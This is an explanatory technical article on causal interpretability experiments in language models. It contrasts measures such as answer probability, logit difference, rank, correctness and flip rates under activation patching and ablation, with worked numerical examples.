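# Measuring answer probability versus answer correctness in causal interpretability experiments

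## What an intervention experiment records

Causal interpretability is the part of AI research that explains a neural network's output by intervention. Researchers change something in the input or inside the network, let the computation continue, and record what happens to the output. With language models, they usually want to know where an answer comes from. For example, if a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", they want to know which part of the network supplied the city, and at what stage. Observation alone cannot answer this, because a pattern inside the network may accompany an answer without contributing to it.

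A language model outputs a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, so an experimenter can measure the effect of an intervention in several ways, which often give different results. The experimenter can record the probability that "Paris" still has, the probability of whatever word the model now produces, or whether that word is correct.

### From a prompt to an answer

These experiments study transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for non-experts who want to try these experiments. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.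 GPT-2 XL, used in much of the early work, has 48 layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack in terms of a residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adopts the same description. The residual stream is a running vector at each token position that continues from the first layer to the last. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far.

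Every layer makes two such additions. The first comes from attention, which consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head reads information from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another, which is how the last token of the prompt, "in", comes to carry information about the Eiffel Tower. Information can only move forward, because each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons. Layers, heads, MLPs and neurons are all components, which are parts of the model on which a researcher can intervene. An activation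 is any value that the model computes.

After the last layer, the unembedding step multiplies the final vector by a matrix to produce a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Ferrando and colleagues point out that logits have no absolute scale, because adding the same amount to all of them does not change the probabilities. Since the probabilities must add up to one, "Paris" can become less probable when the logit of "Rome" rises, even if the logit of "Paris" stays the same.

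A decoding method picks a token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. For a longer answer, the model appends the new token to the prompt and runs again. Patching experiments tend to use prompts whose answer shows up in a single token, which is one reason so many of them are about capital cities and landmarks.

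### The clean, corrupted and patched runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the Eiffel Tower prompt to explain the standard experiment, which runs the same model three times.

In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. Whatever the model answers here is the clean answer. In the corrupted run, the model processes a disturbed version of the input. The experimenter may swap the landmark, so that the prompt becomes "The Colosseum is in" and the answer "Rome", or may keep the words and add random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted input again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation at one chosen place with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that place from the altered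 value. If the model answers "Paris" again, the patched activation carried information about the Eiffel Tower that the rest of the model could use. Repeating the patch for every head, or for every layer and position, shows where such information is.

Activation patching replaces activations from one run with activations from another. Lincroft and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome". They then took the residual-stream vector at layer 20 on the token "Tower", from a run on the matching Eiffel Tower prompt, and put it at the same layer on "um", the last piece of "Colosseum". The model now predicted "Paris". But when they converted the same vector directly into vocabulary scores, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, so the patch had not simply inserted the answer. They caution that the output depended on this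 vector for this pair of prompts, but the same information may also be elsewhere, and another pair of prompts may depend on another place.

The clean answer may be false. Zhang and Nanda built a set of 145 pairs of factual prompts on which GPT-2 XL, undisturbed, reached an accuracy of 49.0%. On about half of such prompts, the clean answer differs from the gold answer, which the dataset counts as correct, so an intervention that restores the clean answer restores a mistake.

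### Denoising, noising and ablation

The experiment above is an example of denoising, in which the experimenter inserts clean activations into a corrupted run and looks for those that restore the answer. In noising, the experimenter inserts activations from the Colosseum run while the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and looks for those that break the answer. Ablation needs no second prompt. It removes a component's contribution by setting its output to a fixed value, such as zero or an average over many inputs.

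| Procedure | Input to the model | What replaces the activation | What the experimenter looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Corrupted | Its value from the clean run | What restores "Paris" |
| Noising | Clean | Its value from the corrupted run | What breaks "Paris" |
| Ablation | Clean | Zero, an average or another fixed value | What breaks "Paris" |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that denoising and noising are not symmetric. Suppose that either of two heads can produce the city on its own. Noising one of them doesn't change the answer, because the other still works, while denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, denoising one doesn't restore the answer, but noising one breaks it. Roughly, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient for the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary.

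Ablation is less selective than patching. While a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component removes all of this information that it held. Patching in activations from a second prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts, so the experimenter can choose what to target. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, and patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" identifies the parts that deal with the language. Ferrando and colleagues also raise the concern that zeros and random noise can push a model into states that it never reaches in ordinary use. If the answer breaks under those conditions, the abnormal state may be more responsible than the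 loss of the component's normal contribution.

Patching is also called interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal tracing, among other names. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term "causal tracing" because some researchers use it only for patching with random noise, and others use it for denoising in general.

### Where the method came from

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to separate the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied the method to language models by treating a neuron or an attention head as the mediator.

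Their case study was gender bias in GPT-2. Given "The nurse said that", the model put 3.1% on "he" and 22.4% on "she", a ratio of about 0.14. Given "The man said that", it put 31.5% on "he" and 2.4% on "she", a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" as the relative change in that ratio. For the indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set a neuron to the value it takes with "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. They did the same with attention heads, using a separate set of sentences, and found that changing 10 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 was enough to match the effect of changing all 144.

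Either "he" or "she" can correctly continue a sentence about a nurse, so the answers in this experiment could not be scored as right or wrong, and a ratio of probabilities was the natural measure. Vig and colleagues found that their results were robust to other scores, but they computed all of those from the same probabilities.

Researchers kept measuring probability when they applied the method to facts, which do have correct answers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They corrupted the input by adding noise to the vectors of the subject's name, then restored one clean activation at a time. Their total effect is the probability of the correct answer in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Their indirect effect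 is the increase in that probability when an activation is restored. Over 1,000 factual prompts, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single vector around layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the average to 15.0% according to the paper's appendix, though the main text reports a gain of 8.7 percentage points, which would make it about 17%. From such results, they concluded that MLPs in the middle layers play a large part in recalling facts, but later studies found that the results depend on the kind of corruption and the measure used.

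Meng and colleagues selected prompts for which greedy decoding produced the correct answer, so the correct token was the model's first choice in every clean run. Its probability averaged only 27.0% in those runs because the rest was spread over a vocabulary of some fifty thousand tokens. After restoration the average was 15.0%, which may be enough for first place on some prompts but not on others, so we cannot infer from it how often the model's answer came back. Meng and colleagues also write that the corrupted run "will likely return an incorrect answer", but the total and indirect effects do not measure how often it did.

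### Three readings of one run

Suppose that in the corrupted run, on the Colosseum prompt, the model assigns a probability of 80% to "Rome" and 5% to "Paris". The experimenter then patches in one attention head from the clean run, and the model now assigns 50% to "Rome" and 35% to "Paris".

The clean-answer probability, which is the probability that this run gives to the answer from the clean run, has risen sevenfold, so the head looks like a major source of "Paris". The generated answer, which is the one the model produces in this run, is still "Rome", so a researcher who counts correct answers records a failure, and the head looks irrelevant. "Rome" counts as a failure even though it is true of the Colosseum, because the gold answer is the one for the clean prompt. The generated-answer confidence, which is the probability of that "Rome", has dropped from 80% to 50%. Taken alone, the drop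 could mean that the head carries information about the landmark, or only that the patch did some damage.

A patch can also turn a wrong answer into a right one while barely changing the probabilities. If "Rome" starts at 42% and "Paris", the correct answer, at 40%, a patch that moves two percentage points from "Rome" to "Paris" makes "Paris" the model's top answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium layer by layer on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted several measures of the same runs. The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15, where that answer overtook its last rivals, and barely changed elsewhere. Its probability jumped around layer 17. The logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a named rival, rose only modestly at that point. A researcher who looked only at rank would place the decisive step two layers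 earlier than one who looked only at probability. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many measures, since each takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most where they conflict.

Papers still differ in which measure they use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends causal tracing to models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and it keeps the old measure, the gain in the correct answer's probability. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models produce words that the prompt has told them to avoid, also scores each patch by the change in the unwanted word's probability. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) instead patches activations from a model's written reasoning. It counts a patch as successful only if the model then generates the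 correct final answer, so a patch that raises that answer from very unlikely to a close second scores zero.

Counting correct answers can also mislead when there are few possible answers, because a disturbance that moves the model off a wrong answer will often move it to the right one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports both accuracy and the mean probability of the correct token. Its patching experiment used 42 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, had answered wrongly. Replacing the model's full state at layer 27 with one from a question it had answered correctly fixed 24 of them (57.1%). In the control, a random state fixed 13 (31.0%), so the patch did better than chance by 11 questions. The count also does not measure how close the model came to answering the remaining 18 correctly.

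## Computing probability, confidence and correctness for one answer

The experimenter first has to choose a reference answer, the answer that the measure will track. It can be the clean answer, the gold answer or the answer to the corrupted prompt. When the model gets the original question wrong, the clean answer and the gold answer lead to different conclusions.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", and an experimenter then ablates one attention head. If the model still answers "Sydney", the ablation has preserved the clean answer (the one given before ablation), even though it is wrong. A switch to either "Canberra" or "Melbourne" would change the clean answer, but only "Canberra" would raise accuracy. An experimenter who wants to know where "Sydney" came from should use the clean answer as the reference and count either switch as evidence that the head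 contributed to it. If the question is whether the head helps the model get capitals right, the reference should be the gold answer, "Canberra", and a switch to it would show that the head did harm on this item.

The choice matters most on tasks that models often fail. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families how many times a letter occurs in a word. The right count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. A measure that tracked the clean answer would mostly have tracked mistakes, so Datta and colleagues used the correct count as the reference in every run. They also computed the probability of the model's own answer minus that of the correct one, which is zero when the model is right and grows as the model favors a wrong answer more strongly.

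Experiments that compare two answers usually use the corrupted prompt's answer as the alternative. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) patched two models that read values from bar charts. They altered each chart to change its correct value, then scored every run by how strongly the model favored the original chart's value over the altered chart's.

### Scores for a single token

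Write z(v) for the logit of token v in a given run. Softmax then gives an answer token a the probability

P(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For clean-answer probability, a is the clean answer, and for generated-answer confidence it is whatever the run itself produces. Under greedy decoding, a single-token answer is by definition the most probable one. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, point out that this score therefore cannot, on its own, reveal to the model that it has made a mistake.

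Log-probability is log P(a), which equals z(a) minus the logarithm of the sum above. Subtracting the log-probability of a rival b cancels the sum and leaves the logit difference, z(a) − z(b). With several rivals, researchers often subtract an average. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patches models that rate their own confidence in one of ten classes, and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine. Datta and colleagues subtract the mean logit of the two most probable wrong tokens. Rank is one plus the number of tokens with a higher logit. Correctness is 1 if the generated answer matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the average correctness over items.

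Researchers often convert a measure M into a normalized effect, so that they can compare components and prompts:

(M patched − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted).

In a denoising experiment, 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. In a noising experiment, the same formula gives 1 when the patch has no effect.

The table applies these formulas to the earlier Eiffel Tower example, in which the patch raised "Paris" from 5% to 35% and lowered "Rome" from 80% to 50%. We assume that the clean run gives "Paris" 80% and "Rome" 5%, and that no other token has a higher probability than either of them. Logarithms are natural.

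| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Log-probability of "Paris" | −0.22 | −3.00 | −1.05 | 0.70 |
| Logit difference, "Paris" minus "Rome" | 2.77 | −2.77 | −0.36 | 0.44 |
| Rank of "Paris" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Correctness, with "Paris" as the gold answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated-answer confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Undefined |

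The same patch restores 70% of the effect, 40% or none, depending on the measure, so a "percent restored" figure means little without the measure's name. The normalized effect is undefined for generated-answer confidence here because the model is as confident of "Paris" in the clean run as it is of "Rome" in the corrupted run, so the difference in the denominator is zero.

A denominator close to zero can also inflate the normalized effect. If the logit difference is 0.2 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.6 in the patched run, the normalized effect is 5, although the patch moved the score by only half a logit. One such item can dominate an average. If a second item's clean and corrupted runs are 5 logits apart and the patch restores 2.5, its effect is 0.5, and the mean of the two effects is 2.75. Dividing the total shift from patching by the total gap between clean and corrupted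 runs gives 3.0/5.1, or 0.59. *Reason to Rote* (2025) averages the correct answer's logits before dividing, which gives similar protection against small denominators.

Other researchers drop the problematic items. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs whose clean score was positive and exceeded the corrupted score by more than 0.5. Niu and colleagues checked that no gap was below one millionth, which rules out division by zero but would still allow a gap of 0.01. They also left effects outside the range from 0 to 1 unchanged, which is sensible because a patch can overshoot the clean score or push the model further from it. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models compare numbers, the gap averaged 10 to 13 logits, so a typical item's gap was large enough to divide by safely.

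A negative denominator can also cause problems. If the model is wrong on the clean prompt, its clean score may be lower than its corrupted score, and the normalized effect then rises as the model gets worse. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) prevents this by dividing by the absolute value of the gap. A higher effect then always means a stronger preference for the right answer, but the clean run scores −1 instead of 1 on items where the gap is negative.

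### Answers of several tokens

To score a longer answer, the experimenter supplies it to the model and records the probability of each token given the prompt and the answer so far. This procedure is called teacher forcing, and the model doesn't have to generate any text. *JET* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate answers, computes each probability over the full vocabulary without adjusting the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens, so the score does not depend on decoding settings.

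If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, the model will write exactly those tokens with probability 0.513, their product, when sampling without adjustments. In practice, researchers add the log-probabilities, which is equivalent and avoids very small numbers. The product tends to be lower for longer answers. An answer of eight tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.43, less than a one-token answer at 0.5. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare questions, therefore compares options by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, which is the exponential of the mean log-probability. For the three tokens above, the geometric mean is about 0.80, which is a typical probability per token and not the probability that the model gives the answer.

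The geometric mean also shrinks the apparent effect of an intervention. If a patch cuts the first token's probability from 0.6 to 0.06 and leaves the other two unchanged, the product falls tenfold, to 0.051, while the geometric mean falls by about half, to 0.37. When an experimenter compares the same answer across runs, its length doesn't change and needs no correction, so the sum of log-probabilities is the simpler choice. Niu and colleagues use this sum, and replace the logit difference with the sum for one answer minus the sum for the other. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) do the same in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*.

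With teacher forcing, once the experimenter has supplied the first piece of "Colosseum", the remaining pieces may have probabilities close to 1, even in a run that would never have started the word. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) therefore distinguishes two ways of patching. Next-token patching measures each step as if the model had written the earlier tokens correctly, and joint-token patching compares the model's distribution over whole sequences with and without the intervention.

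Some researchers score only the first token. *Reason to Rote* justifies this partly by citing an earlier finding that models predict the first token of a name about as accurately as the whole name. Scoring only the first token is riskier for numbers. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, the first token is the leading digit, so a patch that produces a mixture of two numbers can count as a success. For its ablations, the study has the model write out the number and compares all the digits.

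An answer may also have several acceptable wordings, such as "NYC" and "New York City". If the experimenter tracks only "NYC", a patch that merely shifts probability from "NYC" to "New York City" will appear to have removed the answer. The experimenter can avoid this by adding the two probabilities, since the model cannot begin its answer with both. But the probability of "New York" already includes that of "New York City", which starts with the same words, so adding those two would count the longer name twice.

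Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has different tokens for "leaf" with and without a leading space, so the probability of that answer is split between them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses the larger of the two probabilities. Their sum would be a better estimate because only one token can fill the position, although the larger probability is always at least half the sum.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

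Multiple-choice questions don't fully avoid these problems, even though each answer is a single letter. The experimenter compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the response and takes the largest. But a chat model may begin with "Sure" or decline to answer, so the most probable of the four letters may be one the model would not have written.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the first-token choice with the choice in the full text for six chat models. On survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, they disagreed 51.4% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model, whose accuracy was 41.0% by its text and 34.9% by its first token. For one Mistral model, the accuracies were almost equal, at 53.6% and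 53.2%, but the choices still differed on 10.2% of questions. *Look at the Text* (2024), a companion study, found that text answers were more robust than first-token answers to changes in the prompts.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.1% on MMLU when only the probabilities of the option letters were compared. Across the whole vocabulary, its most probable first token was a valid option on only 9.5% of questions, and the correct option on 6.4%. Starting the model's response with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" raised the share of valid first tokens to 99.3% and accuracy over the whole vocabulary to 64.0%. This worked less well for Microsoft's Phi-4-14B, which still began with a valid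 option on only 41.2% of questions. A valid first token can also differ from the model's answer, as with the first word of "A possible answer could be C".

A prompt that quotes another question can leave almost no probability on the permitted replies. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-4B a multiple-choice question and asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable first token was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling these five probabilities to sum to one still produces a forecast, but across three Qwen3 models these forecasts ranked the readers' correctness no better than chance. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers,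 about" raised the ranking score from 0.49 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers, the most probable token overall and the text the model goes on to write. A low total is a warning but does not prove that the score is useless. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one ten-millionth, yet their relative probabilities predicted whether the model's own answer was correct. The ranking score was 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

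For models that reason before they answer, the first token may have little effect on the result. In an experiment in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), Google's Gemma4-31B-it had to begin its solutions to grade-school math problems with first tokens other than its most probable one. The most probable token had a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth most probable about 3 in 10 million, but the model solved nearly the same number of problems with either. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes first-token confidence both raw and rescaled over the option letters, and notes that neither is the probability of the answer the model reaches after reasoning.

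In an intervention experiment, scoring the answer at the place where the model gives it is safer. Jin and colleagues take the words the model wrote before its answer in the unpatched run, supply them in the patched run, and compare the two candidate answers after them.

### Grading written answers

Scoring the full text avoids the mismatch, but a person or a program then has to decide which answer the text contains. Wang and colleagues compared several graders with their own hand-assigned labels for responses to their survey questions. Simple string matching matched the hand label in 55% of responses. A Mistral model they fine-tuned on 1,000 labeled responses reached 99%. Without that training, a Mistral model reached 35%, or 72% with four examples in its prompt.

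Hand-written grading rules can misread answers. The grader in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* takes the first character of the response as the answer if it is a valid option letter, and otherwise searches for a letter standing alone. Read literally, this rule grades a response that begins with "Because" as a B.

The experimenter also has to decide how to record a response that contains no recognizable answer. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao et al., 2026) records it as a parse failure, separate from any answer. This is useful in ablation experiments, because a wrong city and gibberish both score zero for correctness, but gibberish suggests general damage to the model.

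Many researchers now use another language model as the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the share of answers that such a judge accepts is generally a biased estimate of accuracy. Let s be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also sets out,

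measured accuracy = s × true accuracy + f × (1 − true accuracy).

With s at 95% and f at 20%, a true accuracy of 60% gives a measured accuracy of 65%. If an ablation lowers the true accuracy to 30%, the measured accuracy is 42.5%. The measured drop is 22.5 percentage points instead of 30 because the judge's errors multiply every difference in accuracy by s − f, here 0.75. Judging errors of this kind therefore make interventions look weaker than they are.

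Solving the equation for true accuracy gives (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work from 1978. To use it, researchers estimate s and f on a sample that people have also graded. They cannot rely on the judge's overall accuracy because, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns, a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are right. If the judge accepts every answer, s equals f, so the denominator is zero and the formula cannot give the true accuracy.

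The correction also assumes that the hand-graded sample resembles the answers under study. An intervention can change a model's writing style as well as its answers, and the judge may make different errors on the new style. A hand-graded sample from the clean run alone would not reveal those errors, so the experimenter also needs one from the patched run.

### From single items to rates

Once every item has a clean answer, a patched answer and a gold answer, the experimenter can compute several rates. The flip rate is the share of all items on which the intervention changes the answer, and Jin and colleagues call it the output change rate. The preservation rate is one minus the flip rate. Jin and colleagues also compute three rates that depend on whether the clean answer was right:

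- Preservation when correct is the share of initially correct items that stay correct.
- The correct-to-wrong rate is the share of initially correct items that become wrong.
- The wrong-to-correct rate is the share of initially wrong items that become correct.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. An ablation makes 12 of those 60 answers wrong. Of the other 40 answers, it corrects 12, changes 6 to a different wrong answer and leaves 22 unchanged. Accuracy stays at 60%, so it doesn't reflect any of these changes. The flip rate is 30%, preservation when correct is 80% and the wrong-to-correct rate is 30%.

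Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied models compressed to save memory and found that some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, while accuracy stayed similar. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) traces the practice of reporting both flips and changes in probability back to a 2021 study of compressed models. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which also concerns compression, reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders as a control, to count the flips that occur without compression. The same control suits patching experiments, where a flip rate of 1% means little if two clean runs differ by as much.

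Many patching studies keep only the items the model initially answers correctly. The clean answer then matches the gold answer, and the gap between the clean and corrupted scores is usually large enough to divide by. But accuracy on those items starts at 100% and can only fall, so any wrong answers that the intervention would correct are left out. In the example above, the filtered experiment would show a drop from 100% to 80%, and a reader might conclude that the ablated component is essential for accuracy.

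Jin and colleagues trained a model to solve math word problems with two answer options, using latent reasoning tokens, which are internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself in place of written steps. When they replaced all of these vectors with zeros, the model kept 91.9% of its initially correct answers and corrected 18.0% of its initially wrong ones. Its accuracy on a validation set was 86.8%. If it was equally accurate on the test questions, the replacement would have lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points through lost answers and raised it by about 2.4 through corrections.

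They conclude that the original vectors sometimes interfere with a correct prediction. With two options, however, chance alone can correct many wrong answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, the replacement corrected 51.0% of wrong answers at an early point in training, which is about the rate expected by chance. The wrong-to-correct rate therefore needs to be compared with chance before it counts as evidence of interference.

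Corrections can also outnumber new errors. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, check its own answers and then answer again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. If they had kept only the questions that the model first answered correctly, accuracy would have started at 100% and could only have fallen.

Filtering can also remove more items from one condition than from another. Niu and colleagues kept pairs of charts only if both of their models read both charts correctly. When the two charts differed in bar height, legends or labels, each model read both correctly in about 95% of pairs. When they differed in axis scale, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 72.0% of pairs and InternVL3.5-8B in 85.0%. The axis-scale results therefore come from charts that were more heavily selected for being easy for both models.

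## Why probability and correctness can move apart

Under greedy decoding, a one-token answer is the token with the highest probability. Whether the clean answer remains the top token depends on its own probability and on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. An intervention can therefore sharply reduce the clean answer's probability without changing the answer, or change the answer with a much smaller reduction.

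### What a probability implies about the answer

Take a corrupted or patched run, and let c be the clean answer and g the generated answer, both single tokens. Since g is the most probable token,

P(g) ≥ P(c).

Generated-answer confidence is therefore never below clean-answer probability. If the intervention leaves the answer unchanged, the generated answer g and the clean answer c are the same token, so the two measures are equal. If the answer changes, confidence is higher unless c and g tie for the highest probability.

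When P(c), the probability of the clean answer c, is above 50%, c is still the model's answer because all other tokens together have less than 50%. At or below 50%, the answer depends on the probability of the most likely other token. For example, a clean answer at 30% remains the answer if ten other tokens have 7% each, but not if one other token has 40%. The most probable token in a vocabulary of V tokens must have a probability of at least 1/V, so c cannot be the answer if P(c) is below that. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, this limit is about 0.002%. Between 0.002% and 50%, P(c) alone does not show whether the answer changed.

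If the answer changed, the old answer c and the new answer g are different tokens, so their probabilities add up to at most one and P(c) ≤ 1 − P(g). For example, if the new answer has probability 0.9, the old one has probability at most 0.1.

The same reasoning applies to correctness if c is the gold answer instead of the clean answer. A gold-answer probability above one half guarantees a correct answer. Below one half, the answer is correct only if the gold answer is still more probable than every wrong token. If the clean answer is wrong, a clean-answer probability above one half guarantees a mistake.

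When only two answers are permitted and their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the model's answer is correct exactly when the correct option's probability is above one half. With four options, a rescaled probability between one quarter and one half can go with a right or wrong answer, depending on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that this dependence on the wrong options makes multiple-choice accuracy hard to forecast. For each question, they measured the correlation between models' scores and the computing power used to train them, using five families of open models, all now superseded. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score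 was the log-probability of the correct option. Rescaling over the available options reduced that share to about 40%, and scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced it further. The study compared different models, whereas a patching experiment intervenes on one, but the steps from probability to accuracy are the same.

### Two runs with nearly equal probabilities

In a hypothetical model with a vocabulary of eight tokens, the correct answer has a logit of 4 in the clean run and the other seven tokens have logits of 0. One intervention lowers the correct answer's logit to 1 and leaves the rest at 0, which flattens the distribution but keeps the correct answer most likely. Another intervention leaves the correct answer at 4 and raises one other token to 5, which makes that token the most likely answer.

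| | Clean | Flattened | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the clean answer | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Logit of the strongest rival | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Clean-answer probability | 0.886 | 0.280 | 0.261 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.016 | 0.103 | 0.710 |
| Generated-answer confidence | 0.886 | 0.280 | 0.710 |
| Correct under greedy decoding | Yes | Yes | No |

The clean answer's probability is e¹ / (e¹ + 7) = 2.718 / 9.718 = 0.280 in the flattened run and e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁵ + 6) = 54.6 / 209.0 = 0.261 in the switched run. An experimenter who recorded only this probability would report that each intervention removed about 70% of it, even though the answer is still correct in the flattened run and wrong in the switched run.

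Confidence alone would also mislead. It is 0.886 in the clean run, 0.710 in the switched run and 0.280 in the flattened run, so the switched run looks less disturbed than the flattened run, even though only the switched run gives the wrong answer.

The logit difference distinguishes the flattened run from the switched run if the experimenter chooses the right rival token. Against the token that rose to 5, the difference is 4 in the clean run, 1 in the flattened run and −1 in the switched run. Against any of the other six tokens, it is 4 in the switched run, the same as in the clean run. Subtracting the average logit of all seven rivals gives 3.29 in the switched run, which is higher than in the flattened run even though the answer is now wrong. A positive logit difference shows only that the clean answer has a higher logit than the rival used in the formula. To check that it has a higher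 logit than every rival, the experimenter has to find the highest-scoring rival in each run.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

Part of the gap between probability and correctness comes from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, however small its lead, whereas sampling can pick others. A sampler usually divides every logit by a temperature, T, before applying softmax. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and as T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

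At temperature 1, the chance of sampling a correct one-token answer is the total probability of the correct tokens, so expected accuracy over a dataset is the average of that total across its items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses this equality to reduce noise in model evaluations, since reading the probability gives the same average as drawing infinitely many samples. In the eight-token example, expected accuracy under sampling is 88.6% in the clean run, 28.0% in the flattened run and 26.1% in the switched run. Under greedy decoding, accuracy in the same three runs is 100%, 100% and 0%.

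Miller also shows that the decoding method alone can change accuracy. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability for the correct answer varies evenly from 1/3 on the hardest question to 1 on the easiest. Sampling at temperature 1 gives an expected accuracy of 2/3. Under greedy decoding, the model is right whenever its probability for the correct answer is above 1/2, which is true for 3/4 of the questions. Now suppose an ablation lowers each probability by 1/3, so they range from 0 to 2/3. Expected accuracy under sampling falls by 33 percentage points to 1/3, and greedy accuracy falls by 50 points to 1/4.

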